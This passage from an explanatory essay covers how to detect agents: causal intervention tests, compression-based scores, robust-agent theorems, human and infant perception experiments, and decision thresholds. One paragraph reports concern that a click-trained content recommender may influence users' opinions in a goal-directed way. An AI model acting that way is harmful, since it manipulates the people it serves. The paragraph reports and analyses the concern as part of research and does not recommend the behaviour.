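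2. Label a variable a decision if a terminal link leads into its mechanism, and a goal if one leads out. Decisions and goals that terminal links connect belong to the same agent.
3. Start from a diagram of decisions and goals and work out which links between mechanisms it implies. A researcher can use this to check a diagram drawn from theory against experiments.

The first two algorithms provably recover the correct diagram under five assumptions:

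- Each connected group of decisions and goals belongs to a single agent.
- Every agent chooses the best available action after every intervention.
- Agents always break ties in the same way.
- Only decisions have terminal links leading into their mechanisms.
- The experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The procedure relies heavily on the fourth assumption, which rules out false positives by stipulation. With weaker assumptions, it still finds a decision if the experimenter can change which policy is best and the system can respond, but it may also label other things as decisions.

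The assumption about connected groups often fails. If a robot helps a person and shares the person's goal, the procedure counts them as one agent. It also misses an agent whose choice affects its own payoff only by changing how somebody else decides.

The number of agents can also depend on how much detail the graph includes. In *actor-critic* learning, a program's critic forecasts the reward for each action, and its actor uses the forecasts to choose actions. If the graph includes the forecasts, the procedure finds two agents, a critic that aims for accurate forecasts and an actor that aims for high ones. In a coarser graph that omits the forecasts, it finds one agent that pursues reward. This matters less for detection than for assigning responsibility, since both graphs contain an agent.

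The experiments can also reveal goal-directed influence that an ordinary diagram does not show. Some researchers proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that it would have no reason to change the user's opinions. But if developers fit that model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictions, and training then produces a different recommender. *Discovering Agents* takes this as a sign that the recommender may be influencing people in a goal-directed way.

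### Whether compression can tell accident from aim

*Discovering Agents* makes two objections to Orseau and colleagues' approach. One is that there is nothing to compress when there are very few possible behaviours. Recording the mouse's single choice takes 1 bit. Stating whether the mouse wants the cheese or wants to avoid it also takes 1 bit, so describing the choice by its goal saves nothing.

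The other objection is that compression uses only what a system actually does, so an observer who relies on it can mistake the rock for an agent. Suppose the rock could have had any of 1,024 equally likely sizes, so that recording its size takes 10 bits. If the observer considers eight possible goals, specifying "block the pipe" takes 3 bits, and that goal predicts the size exactly. The agent model's description is 7 bits shorter, which favours it by 128 to 1. Someone who searched through 1,000 rocks to find one that fits should add about 10 bits for that search, which would cancel the advantage. But an observer who came across one rock in one pipe has no search to correct for, so the agent model would keep its advantage.

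A defender of compression can reply that the observer should score behaviour across many altered environments. If the observer tries the rock in eight pipes of different widths, the rule "always this size" still takes only 10 bits. The goal model predicts a different size for each pipe and is right only once, so the device model now scores better. Suppose the observer also tests the mouse in 20 settings of the ice and cheese, with no simple pattern to which choice is better. A table of its choices takes 20 bits, but an observer who already has a planner needs only 1 bit to say that the mouse wants cheese.

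This answers both objections if the observer can change the environment, but they remain serious for anyone who has only a recording from one setting. MEG has a related weakness, since it covers only the situations that the system's policy leads to.

Compression can still fail to distinguish an agent from a mechanical system if a short mechanical rule also fits every setting. Suppose the experimenter moves only the cheese, and a toy mouse follows the rule "go to the side where the cheese usually is". In the causal test, the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whichever way it turns. The toy will keep turning towards the cheese, whereas an ideal agent will settle on one direction because it breaks ties consistently. A real mouse might also keep turning towards the cheese, since doing so takes no extra effort. The test would be fairer if one direction took slightly more effort,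 because an agent should stop making that effort once it gains nothing.

The causal test also gives only a yes or no, so a system passes whether it responds to one change or thousands. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it performs afterwards, how many changes it can handle and how many different goals it can take on.

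### Thermostats and frozen policies

A thermostat fails the causal test because it keeps switching the same way after someone replaces its heater with a cooler. Its designers would have designed it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent.

*Discovering Agents* concludes that most policies produced by reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it, also fail the test. Once training ends, the policy is frozen and generally doesn't adapt when its actions start to have different effects. Retraining in the new environment would produce a different policy, so the policy and its training process together pass.

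This conflicts with the result for AlphaGo's policy network, where the goal of winning gave a much better description than the list of weights. The two tests are useful for different predictions. An observer can predict the network's moves from the goal of winning as long as the rules of Go stay the same. But if a new rule gave victory to the player with less territory, the frozen network would keep playing moves that gain territory, and the observer would be wrong to expect it to adapt.

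Including the creation process makes the test much easier to pass. If a plumber picks a rock because it fits the pipe, the plumber and the rock together are an agent, even though the rock may be identical to one that fell in by accident. So when the combined system passes, it contains an agent, but that agent may be only the person who chose or made the object.

In comments on a forum post about *Discovering Agents*, co-author Tom Everitt extends this reasoning to evolution. He thinks a spinal reflex gets its agency from evolution, much as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers, because evolution in a different world would have given people different reflexes. He would like to define "proper agents", such as people, as those that can adapt without being evolved or designed again. That definition would be closer to what an observer usually wants to detect.

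### The same interventions on animals

Psychologists use two similar tests of whether an animal's action is goal-directed, as *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains. In *contingency degradation*, an animal learns to press a lever for food, then the experimenter provides the food whether or not it presses. Providing the food freely changes what the action leads to, as changing the ice does for the mouse. If the animal was pressing to get the food, it should press less. In *outcome devaluation*, the experimenter makes the food less desirable, for instance by letting the animal eat its fill beforehand, and then checks whether the animal still works for the food.

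In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice pressed a lever for a flavoured drink. Before each test they had 45 minutes to drink either that flavour or another one. Mice with limited training pressed significantly less after drinking the flavour they had worked for than after drinking the other one, which shows that they weren't simply full.

With long training, an animal's goal-directed action can become a habit that continues even if the outcome loses its value. The same animal may pass the test early in training and fail it later when pressing the same lever. A habit is much like a frozen policy, so failing the test shows only that this action wasn't adapting at the time, and the animal may still pursue goals in everything else it does.

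A failed intervention can also make an agent look like a device. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that experimenters will mistake goal-directed actions for habits if the outcome hasn't lost its value. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that a version of the contingency test in which responding prevents the reward didn't detect the habits it was meant to detect. An observer should therefore check separately that the system has noticed the change and that the change matters to it.

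Agents built on language models can give equally ambiguous results. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, an agent in a grid had to collect a key to unlock a door on the way to its goal, and it succeeded every time. In another grid, two routes were equally short, but one contained a key that opened nothing, and this key still influenced the agent. Under a strict causal test, the key looks like a goal in its own right, because the agent responds to it even when it has no use, but collecting keys could also be a habit from training.

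### Adapting by reading the situation

Some frozen policies do adapt, because their inputs show the change. Suppose a trained network sees where the cheese is and moves towards it. If the cheese is moved to the other side, the network goes there without any change to its weights. Whether this counts as adapting depends, as with Abel and colleagues' condition of adaptivity, on whether the rule itself has to change or only the output.

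*Discovering Agents* gives a way to separate policies from ordinary choices in repeated games. A *bandit algorithm* repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown odds, and each choice depends on what it won earlier. If the experimenter changes the odds in every round, the earlier results change and so do the later choices. The observer can then leave the earlier rounds out of the graph and draw an arrow straight from the odds to the later policy. A language model with frozen weights could pass this test if its prompt includes the results of earlier rounds, but it would fail if someone cleared the prompt after each round.

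Outside repeated games, the observer usually has to decide by hand which variables are mechanisms. In the comments on the *Discovering Agents* post, the researcher Ryan Carey argued that this leaves the hardest part of identifying agents unsolved. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and how accurate an ant's belief about a coming battle must be before its decision to fight counts as serving its queen. He doubted that these questions have objective answers. Everitt agreed that the method depends on dividing up the variables and said the bandit example shows a natural way to do it.

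Leaving a variable out can also change the labels. Suppose an observer's graph includes a thermometer's blueprint, the thermometer itself and whether its reading is correct. The procedure labels the blueprint as a decision and a correct reading as the goal. It labels the thermometer as the decision if the graph omits the blueprint, and as the goal if the graph omits whether the reading is correct.

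The number of experiments is another obstacle. The basic algorithm may have to try every combination of settings for the other variables before it can rule out an arrow. With *n* variables that have two settings each, this takes up to n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ experiments. The mouse's six variables need at most 192, but 20 variables could need about 10 million, and the system needs time to learn in each one. Zachary Kenton gave a lower estimate in the same comments, that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. He suggested merging variables when the algorithm would take too long. Everitt considered practical algorithms almost irrelevant because he saw the main value of the work as clarifying concepts.

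An observer who only wants to compare an agent model with a device model needs far fewer experiments. The observer need only test a few changes for which the two models predict different behaviour, such as moving the cheese to the left or making the ice reverse the mouse's choice.

### What a system must know in order to adapt

A system may need only one extra rule to adapt to a single change, but adapting to many changes takes much more knowledge. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent that does well under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. They measure performance by *regret*, the difference between the agent's expected utility and the best it could have achieved.

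The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its mind. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, give a small example that we can restate with a lamp. Suppose an agent wins 1 point for correctly guessing whether the lamp is off or on. With a switch in position 0, the lamp is off 70% of the time. The agent learns that the switch will be in position 0 with probability *r*, and that otherwise someone will force the lamp on. It should guess "off" as long as

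0.7 × r > 0.5

An ideal agent therefore changes its guess at r = 5/7. An observer who doesn't know how the lamp works can find this point by trying different values of *r*, then calculate 0.5 ÷ 5/7 = 0.7. In position 1, the lamp is off only 10% of the time, and a similar experiment reveals that too. Because the two probabilities differ, the observer can conclude that the switch affects the lamp. (Ceriscioli and Mohan print a different scoring rule, but their calculation works only if the agent wins by matching.)

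An observer who repeats this for variables further back in the causal chain can reconstruct everything that affects the agent's utility, except in rare, finely balanced cases. If the agent has a little regret, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

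Their theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnoses and bets. It doesn't cover the mouse on ice, because the mouse's choice changes its position. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents that change their environment, including some that act alongside others or see only part of their surroundings. The algorithm in their shorter paper doesn't recover how the decision affects the variables it acts on directly.

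Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goal instead of the environment. They consider an agent that can pursue sequences of up to *n* subgoals and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. By offering it choices between two such goals, an observer can estimate the probability P that an action leads to a given result, with an error of at most

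√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If the probability is 0.75, like the mouse's chance of going where it chose, and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 with 10 subgoals and 0.065 with 100. But if an agent pursues only goals it must reach on the next step, its choices may put no useful limits on these probabilities, even if it acts perfectly. A lack of evidence for a world model therefore doesn't rule out an agent with short-term goals.

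*Summary of robust agents learn causal world model* makes two criticisms of the 2024 result. First, the agent is told directly what has changed, whereas real agents have to find out through their senses. Richens and Everitt anticipate this, arguing that adapting to an unknown change is at least as hard and so requires at least as much knowledge. Second, an observer can reconstruct the model from the agent's choices, but this doesn't show that the agent contains a separate model and consults it. This is right, and it means the theorem is about the information in a policy rather than how the agent thinks.

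The theorem also can't identify an agent by itself, since it assumes that the observer already knows the utility function. A weather simulator can contain an excellent causal model without having a goal. An observer who suspects that a system has a particular goal could still use the theorem to check. They would reconstruct a causal model from the system's choices under some interventions, then use the model and the goal to predict its choices under others.

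## How people detect agents, and whether model comparison predicts them

People often decide that something is an agent after watching it move for a second or two. Psychologists have studied these quick judgements since the 1940s, mostly with simple moving shapes. If people are in effect comparing models, they should see an agent when a goal predicts a movement better than the mechanical explanations they know of, and change their minds when they learn of a better mechanical explanation. The main alternative is that people respond to a few visual cues, such as a sudden turn, without comparing explanations.

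### From a film to a single dot

In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which two triangles and a circle move around near a rectangle, and asked them to describe it. Almost all of them described the shapes as if they were living things with social relationships (Shu, 2018). One description was that a triangle was frustrated because it couldn't harm the circle. According to *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020), people used about as many human terms when later experimenters changed the structure of the display, so the movements probably matter more than how the shapes look.

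The film shows little about how people reach this impression. Someone who has to describe a complicated scene may tell a story because that is easiest. Heider and Simmel also designed the movements, so there were real goals behind them, though these were the designers' goals and not the triangles'.

In 2000, Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman used a much simpler display, in which a single dot crossed an empty field and changed its speed and direction once. People imagined they were looking at particles under a microscope and rated each from 1, "definitely not alive", to 7, "definitely alive". Larger turns and larger changes in speed led to higher ratings. This fits a comparison of explanations, because a particle with nothing near it should keep going in a straight line, and larger changes depart further from that prediction. But it fits the cue account equally well if the turn itself is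 the cue.

The surroundings help to separate the two accounts. If the experimenter adds a stationary rectangle that the dot just reaches as it turns, people tend not to see the turn as intentional. The dot moves exactly as before, but now a collision can explain the turn. But people react this way whether or not the dot leaves the rectangle in the direction that Newton's laws predict. If they are comparing explanations, their mechanical one must be something loose like "it hit something", since a bounce in the wrong direction wouldn't fit an exact calculation.

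Tremoulet and Feldman (2006), in *The influence of spatial context and the role of intentionality*, found that an object's surroundings can raise as well as lower ratings of its animacy. Ratings of whether the object was alive also followed ratings of whether it had intentions. They concluded that seeing something as alive involves, and may require, crediting it with a minimal mental capacity.

### Detecting a chase

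In 2009, Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl published tasks that, unlike ratings of how alive a dot looks, have right answers. In these tasks, one moving disc, the "wolf", chases another, the "sheep". According to Yale Scientific, the observer either picks out the pair or controls the sheep and tries to avoid the wolf for a fixed time. The wolf looks like the other discs, so the observer can identify it only by its motion.

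The experimenters varied *chasing subtlety*, the largest angle by which the wolf may deviate from the direct line to the sheep. At 0° the wolf always heads straight for the sheep, and observers soon find the chase obvious. The chase becomes harder to detect as the angle grows.

Suppose an ordinary disc picks its headings at random from the whole circle, while a wolf with subtlety θ picks them at random from within θ degrees on either side of the direct line to its target. A heading in that range is 180/θ times as probable for a wolf as for an ordinary disc, so it gives an ideal observer log₂(180/θ) bits of evidence for a chase. *Can a hole have a goal?*, which tested whether people can see a moving hole as a pursuer, used ranges of 60°, 120° and 180° as well as direct pursuit.

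| Chasing subtlety | Evidence from each heading in range | Headings needed to pick one pair out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 2.58 bits | 3 |
| 60° | 1.58 bits | 5 |
| 120° | 0.58 bits | 12 |
| 180° | 0 bits | Never enough |

The last column is for ten discs, which form 90 possible pairs of wolf and sheep, so specifying one pair takes 6.5 bits. Model comparison therefore predicts that detection gets gradually harder, and it does. A visual detector tuned to direct approach would produce the same result.

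Experiments that interrupt the chase are more informative. In *Chasing vs. Stalking*, participants controlled the sheep, and the wolf repeatedly broke off its pursuit to stand still, jiggle in place or move at random. The other discs did the same. Only random movement made the wolf much harder to detect, and only when it came in long stretches. Standing still should make little difference to an observer who compares explanations, because the wolf and the other discs do it equally often. The effect of long stretches is harder to explain. Orseau and colleagues' agent score with a fixed goal depends only on the number of mistakes, so ten random headings would lower it equally whether they were scattered or consecutive. An observer who allows for changes of goal would treat a long random stretch differently, since it suggests that the wolf has given up. But a visual system that averaged headings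 over short periods would also make long stretches more disruptive.

Finding a chase takes effort, although some researchers describe the perception of agents as automatic. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* measured *search slopes*, the extra time an observer needs for each object added to the display. Slopes were twice as large for finding a chase as for finding objects of identical colour, so observers apparently check subsets of the objects in turn. This is evidence against a detector that covers the whole display at once, but it doesn't show whether observers weigh explanations or look for a cue within each subset. *Testing model predictions for a chase detection task* uses a model based on attention to predict how quickly and accurately people respond, and describes the mechanisms of chase detection as still poorly understood.

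### What infants expect of a moving circle

Infants can't give ratings, but they look longer at events they don't expect. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, used this to test how one-year-olds interpret a moving circle. The infants watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger one, repeatedly, until they lost interest. The experimenters then removed the barrier and showed two new scenes. In one, the small circle made the same jump, and in the other it went straight to the large circle.

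The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times. This is the expected result if they had learned that the circle takes the shortest available route to the other circle, because the jump no longer had a purpose. If they had learned the rule "the circle jumps", the straight path should have surprised them more. Removing the barrier is the same kind of intervention that Kenton and colleagues use to detect agents, but here it tests the infants' predictions instead of the circle's behaviour.

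A second group of infants had seen the same jumps, but with the barrier out of the circle's way. They didn't look longer at the jump afterwards. The small circle had moved identically for both groups, so a cue that depends only on its motion can't explain the difference. The infants seem to have used a goal to predict the circle's motion only if that goal had explained the earlier jumps.

*Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), which reports similar findings at nine months, argues that infants do this without attributing thoughts. In its example of the chicken that crossed the road, "to get to the other side" explains the crossing by its result, whereas "it wanted to be on the other side" adds a mental state. On this view, the infants' agent model contains a goal and the actual surroundings but no separate beliefs, much like the planner in the triangle experiment,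 which always had the correct map.

Self-motion is the obvious candidate for a simpler cue, since people and animals start moving by themselves and stones don't. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) discusses theories in which infants use cues like this to select what to treat as an agent. Csibra's experiments suggest that infants attribute goals more readily to something that moves by itself, but can also do so without seeing where its motion came from. Infants can also class an object as self-propelled but inanimate. Self-motion thus seems neither necessary nor sufficient for infants to treat something as an agent. It works more like a prior, raising the probability of an agent before the infant has seen whether the movement is efficient.

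Liu and Spelke (2016) report that six-month-olds already expect agents to act efficiently. Older infants use this expectation in more complicated ways. Fourteen-month-olds who see a woman switch on a light with her forehead tend to copy her if her hands were free, but to use their own hands if hers were occupied, presumably because they assume she would have used her hands if she could.

Other results fit a collection of cues better than they fit model comparison. Infants also treat something as an agent if it responds at the right moments, as people do in conversation. Earlier work suggested that timing alone is enough when something responds to the infant directly, but Beier and Carey (2013) found that infants take context into account when they watch two others respond to each other. Beier and Carey conclude that there are two separate mechanisms. A single comparison between an agent model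 and a device model would not obviously produce this difference.

### Running a model of planning backwards

The most detailed evidence that people reason with models comes from research on how they infer goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed people a circle moving through a 17-by-9 grid with a wall and three possible goals, marked A, B and C. Each animation stopped partway, and viewers rated how likely each goal was.

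The matching model, inverse planning, starts with a Boltzmann-rational planner that incurs a penalty of 1 for a straight step and √2 for a diagonal step. It then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each goal, given the map and the moves so far.

For example, in some animations the wall had a gap, and the circle went around the wall instead of through the gap. Suppose B is 10 steps away through the gap and 13 around the wall, while A is 12 steps away through the gap and 11 around. With β = 0.5, someone heading for B would go around with probability 0.18, and someone heading for A with probability 0.62. Seeing the circle go around therefore favours A over B by about 3.4 to 1. Baker and colleagues' participants also favoured A, rating it nearly twice as likely as B. When the wall had no gap, they could infer little from the same movement, because going around was the only way to reach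 either goal.

Baker and colleagues compared four models of what people assume about goals:

- M1 assumes a single goal that never changes.
- M2 lets the goal change, with probability γ after each move.
- M3 allows one subgoal on the way to the final goal.
- H, a simple heuristic, assumes that the goal is whatever the circle last moved towards.

In the first experiment, 16 people judged the circle's goal while it was partway along its path. In the second, another 16 saw the whole path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched one to four complete paths and predicted which of two routes the same circle would take from a new starting place. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average answers, measured on data not used to fit the model.

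| Model | Goal during the path | Goal in hindsight | Predicted route |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2, changing goals | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3, subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H, last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The heuristic did almost as well as M2 in the first experiment because most paths headed plainly towards one goal, and the models' predictions for those paths were the same. It failed when the latest moves were ambiguous and the earlier ones were not. After the circle had gone around a wall with a gap, people still favoured A, while the heuristic rated A and B about equally. People therefore remembered the earlier evidence, but dropped it quickly if the circle turned clearly towards B. M1 couldn't do this because it had to keep counting all the evidence against B.

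In the third experiment, people's judgments about complicated goals were much like those a description-length score would give. People inferred a subgoal when the detour was long or when paths from different starting places all passed through the same square. They didn't infer one when a wall explained the bend or when the paths had no square in common. M3 reproduced this by giving subgoals a lower prior, so that inferring one required stronger evidence.

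All of this is about *which* goal an agent has. The participants had learned beforehand that the circles were intelligent aliens, so they did not have to decide whether there was an agent. Baker and colleagues suggested that the same method could be used to decide this. A higher level would choose between intentional, animate but unintentional, and inanimate explanations of a movement, while a lower level found the best specific explanation of each kind. This is close to Orseau and colleagues' comparison with a third class added, but Baker and colleagues described it as work in progress and did not test it in these experiments.

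### Adding weight, force and collisions

Later studies made the scenes more physical but kept this assumption. In *Adventures in Flatland*, Shu, Kryven and colleagues (2020) simulated two agents and one object, all shown as circles, which could push, carry and block each other. They told 120 people which circles were the agents and asked about the agents' goals, relationship and relative strength. Each person saw 6 of the 30 animations.

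| Correlation with people's average answers | Goals | Relationship | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning with simulated physics | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Best of three models based on cues | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| The true answer | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The planning model predicted people's answers better than the truth did, so it made some of the same mistakes they did. The cue models, which used features such as speed, acceleration and distance, did well on the 400 animations they were trained on but badly on new ones. That is a problem for these particular models, but people have had far more than 400 examples to learn cues from.

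Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*. Two hundred people judged 100 videos, with 20 people judging each video. They identified the correct goal 78% of the time and the correct relationship 89% of the time. A model that simulates both planning and physics was about as accurate as people in three of the four kinds of scene. In the fourth kind, where two agents want to move the same object to different places, the model identified the goals correctly 59% of the time, compared with 76% for people.

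These scenes also show how cues can mislead. When two agents pull an object in opposite directions, all three stay close and move together, as they would if the agents were carrying it together. A neural network trained on the shapes' movements got the relationship wrong in every such scene, often taking rivals for partners. The planning model got it right 91% of the time, because two agents with the same destination would not produce such jerky motion. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general vision and language model from 2025, also fell short of people. But a version of the planning model without physics did well at recognising agents that were ignoring each other, so simulation isn't always necessary.

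### Humans, objects and invisible rods

*A unified psychological space for human perception of physical and social events* (Shu, Peng and colleagues, 2021) tested detection itself. Its 850 clips, each 1 to 1.5 seconds long, show a red dot and a green dot in a box with an exit. In 500 clips both dots are "humans", one trying to leave and the other trying to block it. In 150 a "human" blocks a moving object, and in 200 both dots are objects. Some of these objects collide, and others are joined by a rod, spring or rope that viewers can't see. Thirty students imagined they were watching overhead surveillance footage and sorted the clips into these three types, with 15 students judging each clip.

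They were right for 49% of the clips with two humans, 62% of those with a human and an object, and 68% of those with two objects. Guessing would give 33%.

Shu and colleagues' model gives each dot two scores. The first measures how far the dot's motion departs from simple physics, as predicted by the better-fitting of two learned models, one for collisions and one for springs. The second is the higher of two log-likelihood ratios, one for the goal of leaving and one for the goal of blocking. Each ratio measures how much better that goal predicts the motion than random movement does. This second score closely resembles MEG, which also measures gain over chance for the best goal on a list.

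| Predictor | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|
| Both scores, from a small set of learned features | 0.787 |
| Both scores, using every available feature | 0.747 |
| Neural networks trained on the same clips | 0.344 |
| How often the dots change course | 0.002 |
| One half of the participants predicting the other | 0.728 |

The two scores together predict people's answers about as well as other people's answers do. The number of course changes, the simplest cue, predicts them far less well. A dot that heads straight for the exit never changes course but still looks as if it wants to leave.

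Shu and colleagues also varied how often the "humans" pushed themselves towards their goals, from once every 750 milliseconds to once every 50. More frequent pushes made people more likely to see two humans, with a correlation of 0.42. Model comparison predicts this because more pushes can provide more evidence. Each push is a choice among nine options (eight directions or stopping), so it provides at most 3.2 bits. A 1.5-second clip has room for 30 pushes at the fastest rate, or up to 95 bits, but only two at the slowest, or up to 6.3 bits, which gave people good reason to be unsure.

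People wrongly reported two humans more often when a hidden rod or spring joined two lifeless dots than when the dots merely collided. A rod makes one dot turn whenever the other does, for no visible reason. Someone who knows only about collisions will struggle to explain this mechanically, so the goal explanation wins because the mechanical one is poor. In the triangle experiment, leaving a simple rule out of the device class likewise made the odds for an agent much higher.

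Still, the study does not show that people compare the two explanations. A Bayes factor would reduce the two scores to a single number. Shu and colleagues instead trained a classifier on both scores, which could draw the boundaries between the three types wherever they fitted best. They reported this result for the 450 clips that excluded the less active humans. The scores also have different units, since one is a log likelihood and the other a squared error. Assuming that prediction errors follow a bell curve would allow the squared error to be converted into a log likelihood, and the resulting single number could be tested against the same answers.

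A second experiment comes a little closer. Twenty-five new students watched 160 clips that people had often judged to show a human and an object, and said which dot was the human. They usually picked the dot with the higher goal score. In clips that did contain an object, the human dot also departed further from physics. When both dots were humans, they departed from physics about equally, and people relied on the goal score alone. We would expect this from someone who weighs both explanations and finds that one doesn't help tell the dots apart.

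### Creatures bred by simulated evolution

The experimenters devised all the goals in these studies. Pantelis, Baker and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring the intentional states of autonomous virtual agents*, used virtual creatures that look after themselves. Each has simulated vision and memory and is always in one of four states: attacking, exploring, fleeing or gathering food. People watched the creatures and reported which state each was in. According to a project summary by IGERT, a US graduate training programme, people were right 52% of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing.

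A Bayesian model predicted people's answers well, including their pattern of errors. It combined what a creature was currently doing with the state it had probably been in just before, which is the same idea as the changing goals in M2. People also noticed changes of state without knowing what the states were. When they could invent their own categories, the changes they reported tended to coincide with real ones.

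Pantelis then bred creatures by simulated evolution, keeping those whose behaviour worked, and compared them with unevolved ones. People judged the evolved creatures more intelligent and more human-like, and were better at telling their states apart. If people understand behaviour by assuming that it is roughly rational, they should find rational creatures easier to read. This doesn't imply that people would classify the unevolved creatures as devices, since every creature in the study had goals. Evolution may also have changed something simpler, such as how directly the creatures moved, and people could have been responding to that.

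### What speed and automaticity can settle

The strongest reason to think that people use cues to detect agents is that the impression of an agent is quick and hard to suppress. Adults still see intentions in moving shapes even when experimenters tell them not to. If they were weighing explanations deliberately, they should be able to take into account both the instruction and the fact that they are watching a cartoon.

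But a comparison doesn't have to be deliberate. Baker and colleagues liken this to vision, which works out the shape of a room from a flat image without noticeable effort. They also show that their heuristic is the special case of M2 where γ = 1 and the goal may change after every move. A cue can therefore approximate a comparison with less computation, giving accurate answers in ordinary cases and wrong ones in unusual cases. The speed at which people detect agents is evidence about how the brain reaches an answer, but it doesn't show which answer the brain is approximating.

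Some cues seem to work without any goal. *MOFU* (2025) tested a fluffy robot that can expand and contract, and people rated its animacy on six scales from 1 to 5. Expanding and contracting raised the ratings, as did turning, but only if the robot wasn't already expanding and contracting. Neither movement helps the robot achieve anything, so a model with a goal would not predict them better than a simple rule. Expanding and contracting probably raised the ratings because it resembles breathing. This is good evidence for a cue to life, but people wouldn't infer what a sleeping animal is trying to do from its breathing. The close match between life and intention that Tremoulet and Feldman found for moving objects may not extend to robots like this one.

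The evidence for inference comes from results in which the same movement looks different in different surroundings. The dot's turn stops looking intentional when there is something for it to hit, and the infants' expectations about the jump depended on where the barrier had been. A defender of cues can answer that the cue includes the surroundings, such as "turns with nothing nearby" or "goes around an obstacle", but each addition makes the cue more like a summary of what a model comparison would conclude. However, the bounce in the wrong direction and Beier and Carey's separate mechanisms suggest that people don't carry out the full comparison. On present evidence, model comparison predicts well whether people will see an agent, but it is a poor description of the steps they go through.

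A better test would change the mechanical explanation without changing the motion. An experimenter could show Shu and colleagues' clips again with the hidden rods drawn in. People who rely on the dots' motion should report two humans as often as before, while people who compare explanations should report two humans less often, because they can now see why one dot turns whenever the other does.

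## Setting a threshold for false alarms and missed agents

To decide how to treat an object, the observer needs to know how common agents are and how harmful each kind of mistake would be, as well as the Bayes factor.

The ten-step path to a balloon gave a Bayes factor of about 64, which made an agent very likely when the priors were equal. Now suppose the observer sees the same path in a place where only one object in a thousand is an agent. The prior odds are 1 to 999, so the posterior odds are

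64 × 1/999 ≈ 0.064

This is a probability of about 6%. Among 1,063 objects with evidence this strong, about 64 would be agents and 999 would be devices.

The base rate has to describe the group the object came from. A rate of one agent per thousand objects may be right for everything on a forest floor but far too low for things that move by themselves. An observer who uses the higher rate for moving things can't also count the movement as evidence in the Bayes factor.

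### Acting on a small probability

The observer can make two mistakes. A false alarm is treating a device as an agent, and a miss is treating an agent as a device. Let F and M be the costs of a false alarm and a miss, compared with making the right choice, and let *p* be the probability of an agent. On average, treating the object as an agent costs (1 − p) × F, and treating it as a device costs p × M. The first cost is lower when

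p > F / (F + M)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The observer should then treat the object with a 6% probability of being an agent as one, while still believing it is probably a device. Treating all 1,063 objects as agents would produce 999 false alarms, while treating them all as devices would miss 64 agents, which is as bad as 3,200 false alarms.

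The same rule gives the Bayes factor that the observer needs before acting:

Bayes factor > (F / M) × P(device) / P(agent)

Here P(device) and P(agent) are the prior probabilities. In this example the Bayes factor has to exceed 999/50, or about 20. It would have to exceed 999 if a false alarm were as bad as a missed agent. The other way of recording the start of the path gave a Bayes factor of 29, which is still enough to act on.

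The observer can often also watch for longer before deciding. If the probability of an agent is 6%, treating the object as one has an expected loss of 0.94 × F. A test that settled the question in time would be worth running if running it caused a smaller loss than that.

### Guthrie, Barrett and the cost of missing a predator

Some researchers think that people detect agents too readily because missing one can do more harm than a false alarm. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that we interpret ambiguous things as humanlike because other humans matter so much to us. For instance, people may take thunder for a god's anger. The psychologist Justin Barrett extended this to animals and other agents. He proposed that people have a *hypersensitive agency detection device*, which reacts to slight evidence such as a branch snapping in a dark forest. Once it has detected an agent, people use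 other mental abilities to attribute beliefs and desires to that agent. Both Guthrie and Barrett used the idea to help explain belief in gods and spirits.

The evolutionary argument is an application of *error management theory*, which the psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed in 2000. If one mistake has done more harm than the other over many generations, natural selection should favour minds that make the less harmful one more often. *Religion and Morality* applies this to agents, explaining that mistaking a predator for a rustling tree was worse for our ancestors than the reverse. *The Agential View of Misfortune* compares this with designing a test for lung cancer, where missing a tumour is generally worse than reporting one that isn't there.

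### Biased beliefs and cautious actions

This argument predicts false alarms, but it doesn't show that people's beliefs are wrong. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) gives the example of a man who approaches every woman in a bar and is always turned down. He may overestimate his chances, or he may judge them correctly but mind a missed opportunity much more than a rejection.

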